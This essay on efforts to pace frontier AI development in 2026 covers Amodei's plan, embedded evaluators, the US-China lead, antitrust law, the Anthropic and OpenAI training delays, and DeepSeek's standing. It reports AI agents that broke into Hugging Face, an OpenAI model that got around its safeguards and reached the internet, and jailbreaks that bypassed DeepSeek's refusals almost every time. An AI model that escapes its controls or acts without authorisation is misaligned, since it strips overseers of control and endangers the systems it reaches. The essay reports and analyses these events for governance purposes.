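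In late July, employees of the leading companies urged the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). "Automated AI development" means AI systems building their successors. The signatories wanted the tools to be ready in case a slowdown became necessary, but did not call for one immediately (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

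The statement therefore has no reference class and creates no duty. Its signatories accept that any laboratory would lose too much by slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the statement and said the company had helped shape its wording.

The list had 1,273 signatories two days after publication. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) names some of their employers, including xAI, Mistral, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Both xAI and Mistral received failing grades in the July safety index, so staff at a company with a poor record may still want everyone to slow down. But employees can't commit their employer to anything. None of the employers Le360 names is Chinese.

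A first-day copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 1,134 signatories. Of these, 267, or nearly a quarter, were anonymous, even though senior executives had signed the statement too. Walking out against an employer's wishes would be a much bigger step for these early signatories than signing was.

### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the most detailed plan in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for acting now: AI has begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". Amodei fears that within six to twelve months such a swarm could be able to take over the entire internet.

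In this plan, pacing means that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outsiders confirm that they have. The plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order, and each has its own reference class.

The first step has no reference class, because Anthropic committed itself to it whatever its rivals did. The company promised to give a team of outside evaluators access like that of its employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei also asks governments to require other frontier companies to do the same. In November he reported that the evaluators had started work. They are six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to Anthropic's October announcement, the company can't veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions.

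In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Whether a company counts would depend on both its capabilities and its country's political system. Mistral would count if its models were advanced enough, since France is a democracy, but Alibaba and DeepSeek would not count however careful they were. Amodei notes that some forms of this coordination are legally difficult and need government support. That support could also help if a company refused to join. If xAI stayed out of a voluntary agreement, the others would have to decide whether to go on without it, whereas a law would bind xAI too.

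The third step is for democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". The participants in this step are states, so DeepSeek would be included through the Chinese government. Amodei seems to expect only narrow agreements at first. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) describes a television interview in which he granted only that the United States and China could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. Either government could use the hotline to warn the other about an accident, but not to check whether anyone has slowed down.

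In November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Two of them are a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement and a requirement to pace frontier development. A law based on these principles would bind every frontier developer under its jurisdiction, and each company would have to comply whether or not it could persuade the others to.

### Verification as a condition for counting a rival

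If a firm promises to slow down only when its rivals "verifiably" do, it has to treat a rival it can't check as one that hasn't slowed down. A secretive company could therefore halt all its training without obliging the firm to slow down.

This means that an agreement with a large reference class can fail even when every laboratory complies. Suppose Anthropic will slow down only if the other six laboratories on the walkout list can all prove that they have slowed down, and all six have. If each has a 90% chance of being able to prove it, independently of the others, the chance that all six can is about 53%. If the chance is 90% for each of the four Western laboratories but only 50% each for Alibaba and DeepSeek, the chance that all six can prove it falls to 16%.

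The proof would also have to cover activity that outsiders can't easily see. Rivals can examine a company's public models, but a company can stop releasing models and keep training them, or use its unreleased models for AI research. Embedded evaluators can see the training process as well as the finished product, which is why Amodei calls them the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable.

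Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that such evaluators would be independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also argues that pay could compromise the evaluators. They would have a reason to please Anthropic if they earned as much as its engineers and the money came from people invested in the company, while if they earned a fifth as much, many would eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf thinks the likely result resembles Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

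If Karpf is right, captured evaluators do more harm under a reciprocal commitment than under a unilateral one. When they approve a company's own safety work, they falsely reassure the public about one company. But when rivals rely on them to decide whether to slow down, every careful firm may hold back while the company that captured its evaluators pulls ahead. The danger might be smaller if the same evaluators worked inside several competing companies, since each would have a reason to complain about leniency towards the others. It would be smaller still if a government paid the evaluators.

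None of this helps with China unless the Chinese government admits evaluators whom Americans trust and the US government admits evaluators whom the Chinese trust. Until then, if "verifiably" is read strictly, Chinese laboratories still count among the rivals but cannot take part.

### The argument for starting with democratic countries

Amodei's plan avoids this problem by not waiting for China. American companies are ahead of Chinese ones, so they have some time to slow down. In a passage that Shultz quotes, Amodei says that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed down by more than that, Chinese projects would overtake them. Amodei predicts that those projects would take the risks American companies are trying to avoid, and that even without an accident, China could dominate democracies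 militarily.

The American lead over China therefore limits how much developers can slow down, and Amodei wants to protect it. The United States would refuse to sell China advanced chips or the machines for making them. It would also crack down on unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the answers of someone else's model, and AI companies would guard their models better against theft.

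Suppose the American leader is 12 months of normal progress away from a dangerous level of ability, and the closest Chinese developer is 6 months behind the leader. The Chinese developer will reach that level in 18 months, so the Americans' budget is the 6 months they can delay without losing first place. If export controls cut the Chinese developer's speed by a quarter, it will need 24 months, and the Americans can delay by 12.

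Starting with democracies also has practical advantages. The companies mostly operate under a single government, which can pass one law for all of them, and evaluators can get into their offices. An agreement among five firms based in the same one or two cities is also easier to reach than a treaty between superpowers.

However, Amodei also says that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Chinese developers are only some months behind, so step two can't provide that much extra time unless export controls widen the lead a good deal or China slows down as well. Step three therefore looks more like a condition for the plan's success than a later extension of it.

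Amodei's limit also lets one Chinese company determine how long every democratic company can slow down, even though that company is outside step two and has promised nothing. If a single Chinese developer closes the gap to two months, the allowable slowdown shrinks to about two months for all the democratic companies, even if every other Chinese developer is far behind. The limit applies the lead clause from Anthropic's policy to a group of countries.

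### How long is the lead?

The reply to Amodei is that nobody knows with much confidence how large the lead is. In the example, a lead of 3 months instead of 6 would reduce the possible delay from 6 months to 3, or from 12 months to 8 with export controls. If the Americans believed they had 6 months but had 3, they would find out when the Chinese model appeared. A government that knew only that the lead was between 3 and 6 months would probably plan for 3, so uncertainty alone could halve the possible delay.

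Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions whether there is a single lead to measure. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other uses AI in more factories, phones and schools. China could be ahead in robots and the United States in military software. An American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October. Bauschard thinks the gap that matters is a specific one that changes what one side can do to the other, such as an ability to attack weapons systems in ways the other side can't detect or repair.

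Measuring the lead this way makes the plan harder to apply, but it might also allow a longer slowdown than comparing each country's best models would. If the fear is military domination, a Chinese model that scores slightly higher on a general test is not enough to justify speeding up. China would also need to build the drones, train the units and keep them supplied. Bauschard adds that by available estimates the United States has more than ten times as many data centers as China. Amodei might answer that AI able to improve itself would turn a small gap between models into a large one before anyone could build the drones.

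Bauschard also argues that Amodei is inconsistent, because he worries that advanced AI may escape human control but assumes that the Chinese state could control the same systems. If control is as hard as Amodei says, a Chinese lead might end in disaster for China too, which would give its government its own reason to slow down. Shultz similarly objects that Amodei offers no evidence for the view that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI.

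An overwhelming lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, a research group, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Export controls strong enough to allow a long slowdown would make Beijing more tempted to do so.

The reply tends to leave out a point in Amodei's favor. If Chinese developers rely partly on distillation, they will slow down when progress on the American models they copy slows, so the lead would shrink more slowly than in the example. Shultz thinks complaints about distillation are commercial ones presented as security concerns. That may be so, but the more common distillation is, the safer an American slowdown becomes.

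By November, Amodei was putting less weight on the size of the lead. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei now argues the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills for this purpose: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Mowshowitz, who has often criticised Anthropic, agrees with all of it. "Reasonable precautions" is a looser standard than a slowdown limited by the lead, and it doesn't require calculating the lead first.

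### The White House Accord

On September 29 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement. ("Super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence.) The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. All six companies are American, so the accord includes no Chinese or European developer. Nvidia mainly sells chips to the others, so only five of the signatories are among the developers discussed in this history.

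*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of control at any company that trains and deploys frontier models. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, and makes sure they don't hack into systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

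None of these duties depends on what rivals do. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes the signatories as writing that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The signatories also committed to the four layers whether or not Congress turns them into law. If Meta dropped its auditor, OpenAI would still have to keep its own, and a reckless release by DeepSeek would not change any signatory's duties. Of the five proposals, the accord is the least vulnerable to rivals staying out.

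The accord is sturdy partly because it requires so little. Its four layers are procedures, and a company could carry out all of them without slowing down. Deutscher notes that the participants had already adopted several of the practices. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found that the government had announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves.

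The audits would not do much for a reciprocal commitment either. The auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board, so a rival would learn whether the controls worked only if the company chose to tell it. The accord does ask for outsiders to look, and Amodei says it advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators, but an auditor who checks whether controls work has a narrower job than an evaluator who can follow a training run from the inside.

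Among the signatories, Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta used nearly the same words, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, seemed to regard the matter as settled. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. If those meetings produced a limit on speed, the signatories would have to decide what to do about everyone who had not signed, and would also face a legal problem.

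### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. If several AI companies agreed to train or release models more slowly, a court could treat that as such an agreement, and good intentions might not be a defence. In 1978 an engineers' society argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned its members from competing on price because cheap engineering was dangerous. The Court rejected this defence, holding that competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is unsafe.

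A company may still decide on its own to slow down, and it may watch its rivals while deciding. Competitors may jointly ask the government for a law, but they may not reach an understanding with each other to slow down.

Reciprocal promises to slow down come close to inviting collusion. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, acted against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive told investors on a public call that the company would stop competing so hard on price if its one rival did the same. The Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled. A cautious lawyer would notice that "We will slow down if the others verifiably do" has much the same form, though its purpose is very different and regulators may well see it differently.

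On September 18, 2026, less than a week after Amodei's essay became public, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers pay for access to the best models, and a slowdown would give them worse ones for the same money.

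To win, the plaintiffs would have to show that the companies agreed on something. Similar public statements are fairly weak evidence of an agreement, because each executive could conclude independently that AI is moving too fast. However, the four defendants are the same companies whose leaders, according to Shultz, were brought into dialogue by Amodei's essay. Meta, whose chief executive was still trying to join in, is not a defendant.

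The law therefore affects how a company can describe its reference class. A commitment works better when it specifies which rivals must slow down, by how much and with what proof, but that precision also makes it look more like the terms of a deal. This may be one reason companies prefer phrases such as "relevant competitors" and "at or near the frontier", though they have other reasons to be vague.

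Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks. Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. They think the companies could hold properly structured safety talks without one. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

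The answer probably depends on what the companies want to discuss. They can share a method for detecting dangerous behaviour, or write a common testing standard, with little legal risk. Limits on the rate of progress, the part of step two that would slow anything down, are riskier. The president's approval wouldn't protect such limits from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies weren't immune just because federal officials had known about their price-fixing and tacitly approved it. Only Congress can create an exemption, and it would have to set the reference class in law by specifying which companies were covered.

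### Who gains from a slower race

Karpf's main objection is that the company asking everyone to slow down is the one that is winning. When Amodei's essay appeared, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just made a profit two quarters in a row. Karpf accepts that Amodei's worry is sincere but says that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic. For example, the government would require the whole industry to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. Karpf also says that Anthropic will revise any part of the plan that gets in its way.

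Whether the leader gains depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the leading company's best model scores 160 on some index of ability and a follower's scores 150. If a rule lets each company improve by at most 5 points a year, and both improve by the maximum, the scores after two years are 170 and 160. The leader is still 10 points ahead and has had two years of sales without the risk of being overtaken. But if the rule bars every company from going above 165 until the science of safety improves, the follower can catch up. Amodei talks of limiting the *rate* of progress, which is closer to the first rule, so Karpf's suspicion is reasonable.

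The objection doesn't settle whether the plan is good, because a rule can help the company that proposed it and still protect everyone else. Shultz, who is critical of Amodei on China, welcomes the embedded evaluators and wants Congress to require them. The objection also doesn't apply to a company that slows down alone, since that company loses part of its lead. Anthropic has since delayed a training run without waiting for rivals to do the same.

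Others think the gains would go abroad. Leavy (2026) makes that charge in its title, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Karpf and Leavy could both be right, because they are thinking of different rivals. A speed limit that covered only democratic countries would protect Anthropic from OpenAI and xAI, which would also have to obey it, but would leave all three exposed to DeepSeek in China.

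A cap on ability would answer Karpf's objection better than a speed limit, but it would strengthen Leavy's, because developers outside the agreement would not have to stop at the cap. It would also create a problem for Anthropic's existing promises, because their lead clause would lapse once a follower caught up.

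## The training delays of autumn 2026, made without waiting for rivals

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models in September 2026. In November, Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next one. Neither company made its delay depend on a rival doing the same, so the two cases are a rough test of whether clauses about rivals describe what companies do when slowing down has drawbacks for them.

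### Anthropic's finding about its own research

Anthropic announced its delay three weeks after a finding that could have triggered its promises about competitors. On November 2, it wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for progress accelerated by AI (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). On November 10, it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this finding on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, not on what it had observed from current models. It didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them or when.

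The system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety tests) for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest released model, is dated the day before. In it, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, but said it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the card assesses one finished model, while the filing describes where the company's research is heading. Under Anthropic's policy, either observing or expecting a doubling of progress meets the threshold.

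Counting expectations makes sense because a new model's test scores reflect research from months earlier, so a company that waits for them may learn of a doubling too late to act on it. Anthropic admits in the filing that it has missed an acceleration before. The drawback is that outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen.

METR, the nonprofit whose staff work inside Anthropic as evaluators, came closest to checking how much AI is speeding up the company's progress. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the speed-up. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR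 analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other laboratories' models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, which put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. By METR's calculation, figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, so the public statement was only just true. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but said Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold by then. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. So people with the company's own records couldn't be sure whether it crossed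 the threshold in July or later.

### Did the finding trigger a promise about competitors?

Anthropic said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" of the finding. Anyone applying its three competitor scenarios therefore has to infer both what the policy means and what rivals are doing.

The lead clause matters most, since it could have obliged Anthropic to delay. It applies only if Anthropic has a highly capable model. The finding probably meets that condition, because the policy defines such a model by the same threshold. On a stricter reading, the clause can't apply until a later model arrives, because the expected models don't exist yet and Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 isn't one of them.

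The clause also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, and this condition is probably not met. Amodei wrote on November 30 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose OpenAI is three months behind Anthropic. If "soon" means within six months, OpenAI counts and Anthropic has no duty to delay, but if it means within one month, Anthropic must delay. The policy gives no figure, but most people would consider three months soon.

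To show that the clause applied, Anthropic would need to know how fast progress is accelerating inside OpenAI and Google DeepMind, how much of that is due to AI, and what their unreleased models can do. METR had 11 weeks of access to Anthropic and still couldn't narrow its estimate much. Anthropic presumably knows far less about its competitors than METR learned about Anthropic. The lower figure of 1.4 for several laboratories together might mean that the others have sped up less, but it is weak evidence of what any one of them will have by spring.

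Secrecy makes this problem worse. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a sensible precaution, but if OpenAI had its own lead clause, it couldn't use the published assessment to work out how close Anthropic was. Each company's secrecy would therefore help keep the other's clause from applying.

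The matching clause probably didn't apply either, because it requires strong evidence that every close competitor is careful. If OpenAI is close enough to keep the lead clause from applying, it also counts as a close competitor here, and its trouble in September makes it hard to show that it is careful. Anthropic would then have no duty to match Google DeepMind, however careful Google DeepMind was. The duty couldn't begin until Anthropic had evidence that OpenAI had repaired its controls, and similar evidence about every other close rival.

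The adoption clause doesn't depend on the finding and wouldn't necessarily require a delay. OpenAI's new monitoring of its agents could be something for Anthropic to copy, but Amodei doesn't describe Anthropic's security work as an attempt to catch up with anyone.

So the likeliest answer is that none of the three scenarios obliged Anthropic to wait.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic delayed training its next model without waiting for rivals. It had planned to begin pretraining, the first stage of training, in November, but Amodei announced on November 30 that it would start in January at the earliest. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation that it had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, and wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei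 said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Amodei mentions only the new standard in explaining the delay. The November 10 finding could plausibly have contributed too, since faster research makes security more urgent.

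Little in Anthropic's own documents suggested that it would slow down without its rivals. In late October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the original filing as ruling out any unilateral slowdown by Anthropic, apart from its embedded evaluators. That was a fair reading, and it fitted the company's refusal to promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations alone. A month later, Anthropic slowed down without having promised to. This suggests that reciprocal clauses can be a poor guide to what a firm will do voluntarily, because they set only a minimum.

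How much more depends on how far the delay set Anthropic back. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. If Anthropic leads its nearest American rival by three months, six weeks is almost half the lead. Amodei puts Chinese developers no more than 6 to 12 months behind in most cases, and six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

These fractions overstate the loss if research continues during the delay. A company can test ideas on smaller models and use the results when the large run begins. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its own model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because a company may lose customers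 during a six-week gap before its next product, yet the gap may hardly change when AI becomes dangerous.

Investors didn't seem worried that Anthropic would lose customers over the delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after they began trading. Other news may have moved the price, but the rise gives no sign that announcing a short delay does a firm much harm.

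A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to spend the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, someone inside the company would probably expose a fake delay. The embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them publish what they saw.

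### OpenAI's September delay

OpenAI acted under more pressure. It stopped training its most advanced models after an internal model got around its security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, notes that the company had already paused training for two weeks in late July.

In a technical report on September 25, OpenAI said that before starting again, it would confirm that it had closed the gap in its controls and then have testers attack the system again. It also delayed the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the danger of unauthorised behaviour, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

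All of these conditions concern OpenAI's own systems, so the company could meet them, and had to, whatever its competitors did. Its later account mentions rivals only as part of the downside of delaying. By the end of November, both companies had acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

OpenAI's case is weaker evidence than Anthropic's that a firm will make sacrifices for everyone's safety. OpenAI had recently admitted to dozens of incidents involving its agents, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia. If it had carried on and another agent had escaped, it could have faced lawsuits and angry governments whatever its rivals were doing, so it had its own reasons to stop. The collective action problem is most serious when a firm loses out by being cautious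 and others get most of the benefit.

### The 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days proposed for law

Along with the delay, Anthropic adopted an experimental waiting period. When it finishes training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a better one. For legislation covering the industry, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long, which a government agency could extend.

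Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 60 days. If its researchers must wait 14 days to use each one, they work with the previous model for those 14 days and the newest for the remaining 46. With a 60-day wait, they get each model only when its successor is ready, so they never use the company's best model to build the next one. A 90-day wait puts them further behind.

Lifland's group estimated the median effect of each step, with wide uncertainty.

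| Step | Who has to follow it | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Anthropic, once | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic, as an experiment | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Frontier companies, if a law requires it | The same two milestones come about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

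For its figures on the waiting periods, the group assumed that companies apply the waits throughout the period of rapid self-improvement. For the longer wait, it also assumed a start in January 2027 and a new wait for every small improvement, which it calls generous.

### Why a firm might wait weeks but not months

One reading of these events is that firms will act alone when doing so delays them by only weeks. Another is that the difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days shows how much still depends on other companies. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on the delay, gives an example in which both could be true. Suppose Anthropic believes that things have an 80% chance of going well if it develops advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if someone else does. It would then expect stopping altogether to make a good outcome less likely.

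A short delay could still be worthwhile. Suppose six weeks of security work would raise Anthropic's chance of success from 80% to 82%, but with a 5% risk that a rival overtakes it, which would lower the chance to 60%. The overall chance is 0.95 × 82% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 81%, slightly better than not waiting. Now suppose three months of work would raise the chance to 84%, but with a 25% risk of being overtaken. The overall chance falls to 78%, so Anthropic would do better not to wait. If a law removed that risk by making its rivals wait too, the three-month delay would give the best result, 84%.

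The commenter's figures assume that Anthropic is the safer developer, and the other figures are invented. Still, they show that a firm can sincerely delay alone for six weeks and yet refuse to delay for three months without a law.

The second reading is too strong if it attributes the whole difference to fear of rivals. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment, and a company might reasonably start with a short period to learn how to keep a new model out of its research. If Anthropic keeps the wait at 14 days after the method is shown to work, competition will become the more likely explanation.

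Even the six-week delay may have depended on rivals more than its announcement suggests. RogerDearnaley thinks Anthropic felt able to slow down partly because Chinese companies were falling behind as distillation became harder, and because OpenAI had already lost about as much time in the autumn. If so, Anthropic was responding to a group of rivals that it never named. Anthropic's explanation doesn't confirm this, though Amodei was clearly thinking about the gaps between companies.

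Two cases are too few to show how common unilateral delays are. A company that considers a delay and rejects it because of a competitor has no reason to announce the decision, so the public hears mainly about delays that happened. Both companies were at or near the front when they slowed down, so the delays are poor evidence of what either would do if a rival overtook it.

Lifland doubts that weeks or a few months would be enough. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, because nobody is close to knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system. It wants developers to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and it wants governments to then negotiate an international slowdown. By Amodei's figures, American companies could normally wait two months and still be ahead of their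 Chinese rivals, but they couldn't wait several years.

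## DeepSeek and other open-weight developers outside the pledges

How long American companies can wait depends partly on how close their Chinese rivals are. The best known is DeepSeek, a start-up that has not made reciprocal commitments like those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Whether it should count as a rival under those commitments depends on what its models can do, how well they resist misuse and what the company has promised.

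### How far behind DeepSeek is

The most detailed public measurement of DeepSeek comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government. In April 2026 CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro nine sets of problems in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then estimated a single score for each model, taking into account the difficulty of the problems. V4 Pro scored 800, which made it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older.

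The best model in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. On CAISI's scale, every extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. If V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. V4 Pro was almost level with GPT-5.5 in mathematics contests, but on hard hacking problems CAISI estimated V4 Pro's success rate at 32%, against 71% for GPT-5.5.

DeepSeek's own figures were more flattering. On the tests it chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results, and some were private, which matters because public test questions may be in a model's training data. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and estimated that open-weight models trailed by 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 months on public ones.

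Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. In a simulated attack on a company's network, V4 Pro did worse than a model released seven months before it, which had not been among the best at hacking even then. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models of 2025, so the best open-weight models were catching up.

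The newest measurement, from October, is in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* by Barry of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It puts the best open-weight model, by then GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking. In May, Epoch AI had put the average gap in general ability at four months.

The same month Barry's figure appeared, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the best Chinese models were only about 3 percent behind their American rivals in performance, the smallest gap on record. China Daily is a state newspaper, but its figure doesn't necessarily contradict the others. If the leading models take six months to improve by 3 percent on some test, a model that is 3 percent behind is also six months behind.

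For DeepSeek itself, then, the tests suggest a gap of five to eight months, and they date from before its October model, V4.1 Flash.

### What the November chip rule may change

The gap may now widen. On November 19, 2026, a US rule took effect that requires licences when overseas data centres use advanced American chips to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. These data centres had let Chinese developers use Nvidia's chips without importing them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who say that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, normally releases a major model every six months but expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

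Z.ai is already late with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One of the newspaper's sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' improved defenses against distillation and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also discusses these two pressures together. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap at up to nine months.

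Slower releases would widen the gap even if each new model were as competitive as the last. Suppose a company's models are four months behind the leaders when they come out. If it releases one every six months, it is ten months behind just before the next release and seven months behind on average. If it releases one a year, the gap grows to 16 months just before each release and averages ten.

However, a commitment that counts every Chinese developer depends on whichever one is closest. If two such companies each released one model a year, six months apart, the better of the two would never be more than ten months behind. There are many more than two, and Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American champions with dozens of strong Chinese developers. Restrictions that slow each Chinese developer may therefore have less effect on the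 gap that matters for a lead clause.

Chinese companies may also learn to manage with less computing power. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform as well as models three or four times that size. If so, the rule will hurt Z.ai less than its missed deadline suggests.

### Tests of DeepSeek's safeguards

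CAISI first evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and reported shortcomings in their security and performance. DeepSeek released V4 Pro the following spring, and it looked safe at first. When researchers at FAR.AI, which tests AI systems for weaknesses, asked it directly for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, it refused every time.

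Simple tricks could bypass those refusals. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that three kinds of attack each succeeded at least 98% of the time in every area tested. The quickest took about 15 minutes and no special skill. It had already been published for use against an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked on V4 Pro without changes. The model stayed nearly as capable in biology, chemistry and programming while under attack, so its answers could have been useful.

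FAR.AI ran these attacks through DeepSeek's own online service, where DeepSeek could have added filters or monitoring, as closed developers do. Any it had added did not stop the attacks. When AISI tested V4 Pro's hacking skills, the model occasionally refused a task, but the testers easily got round the refusals.

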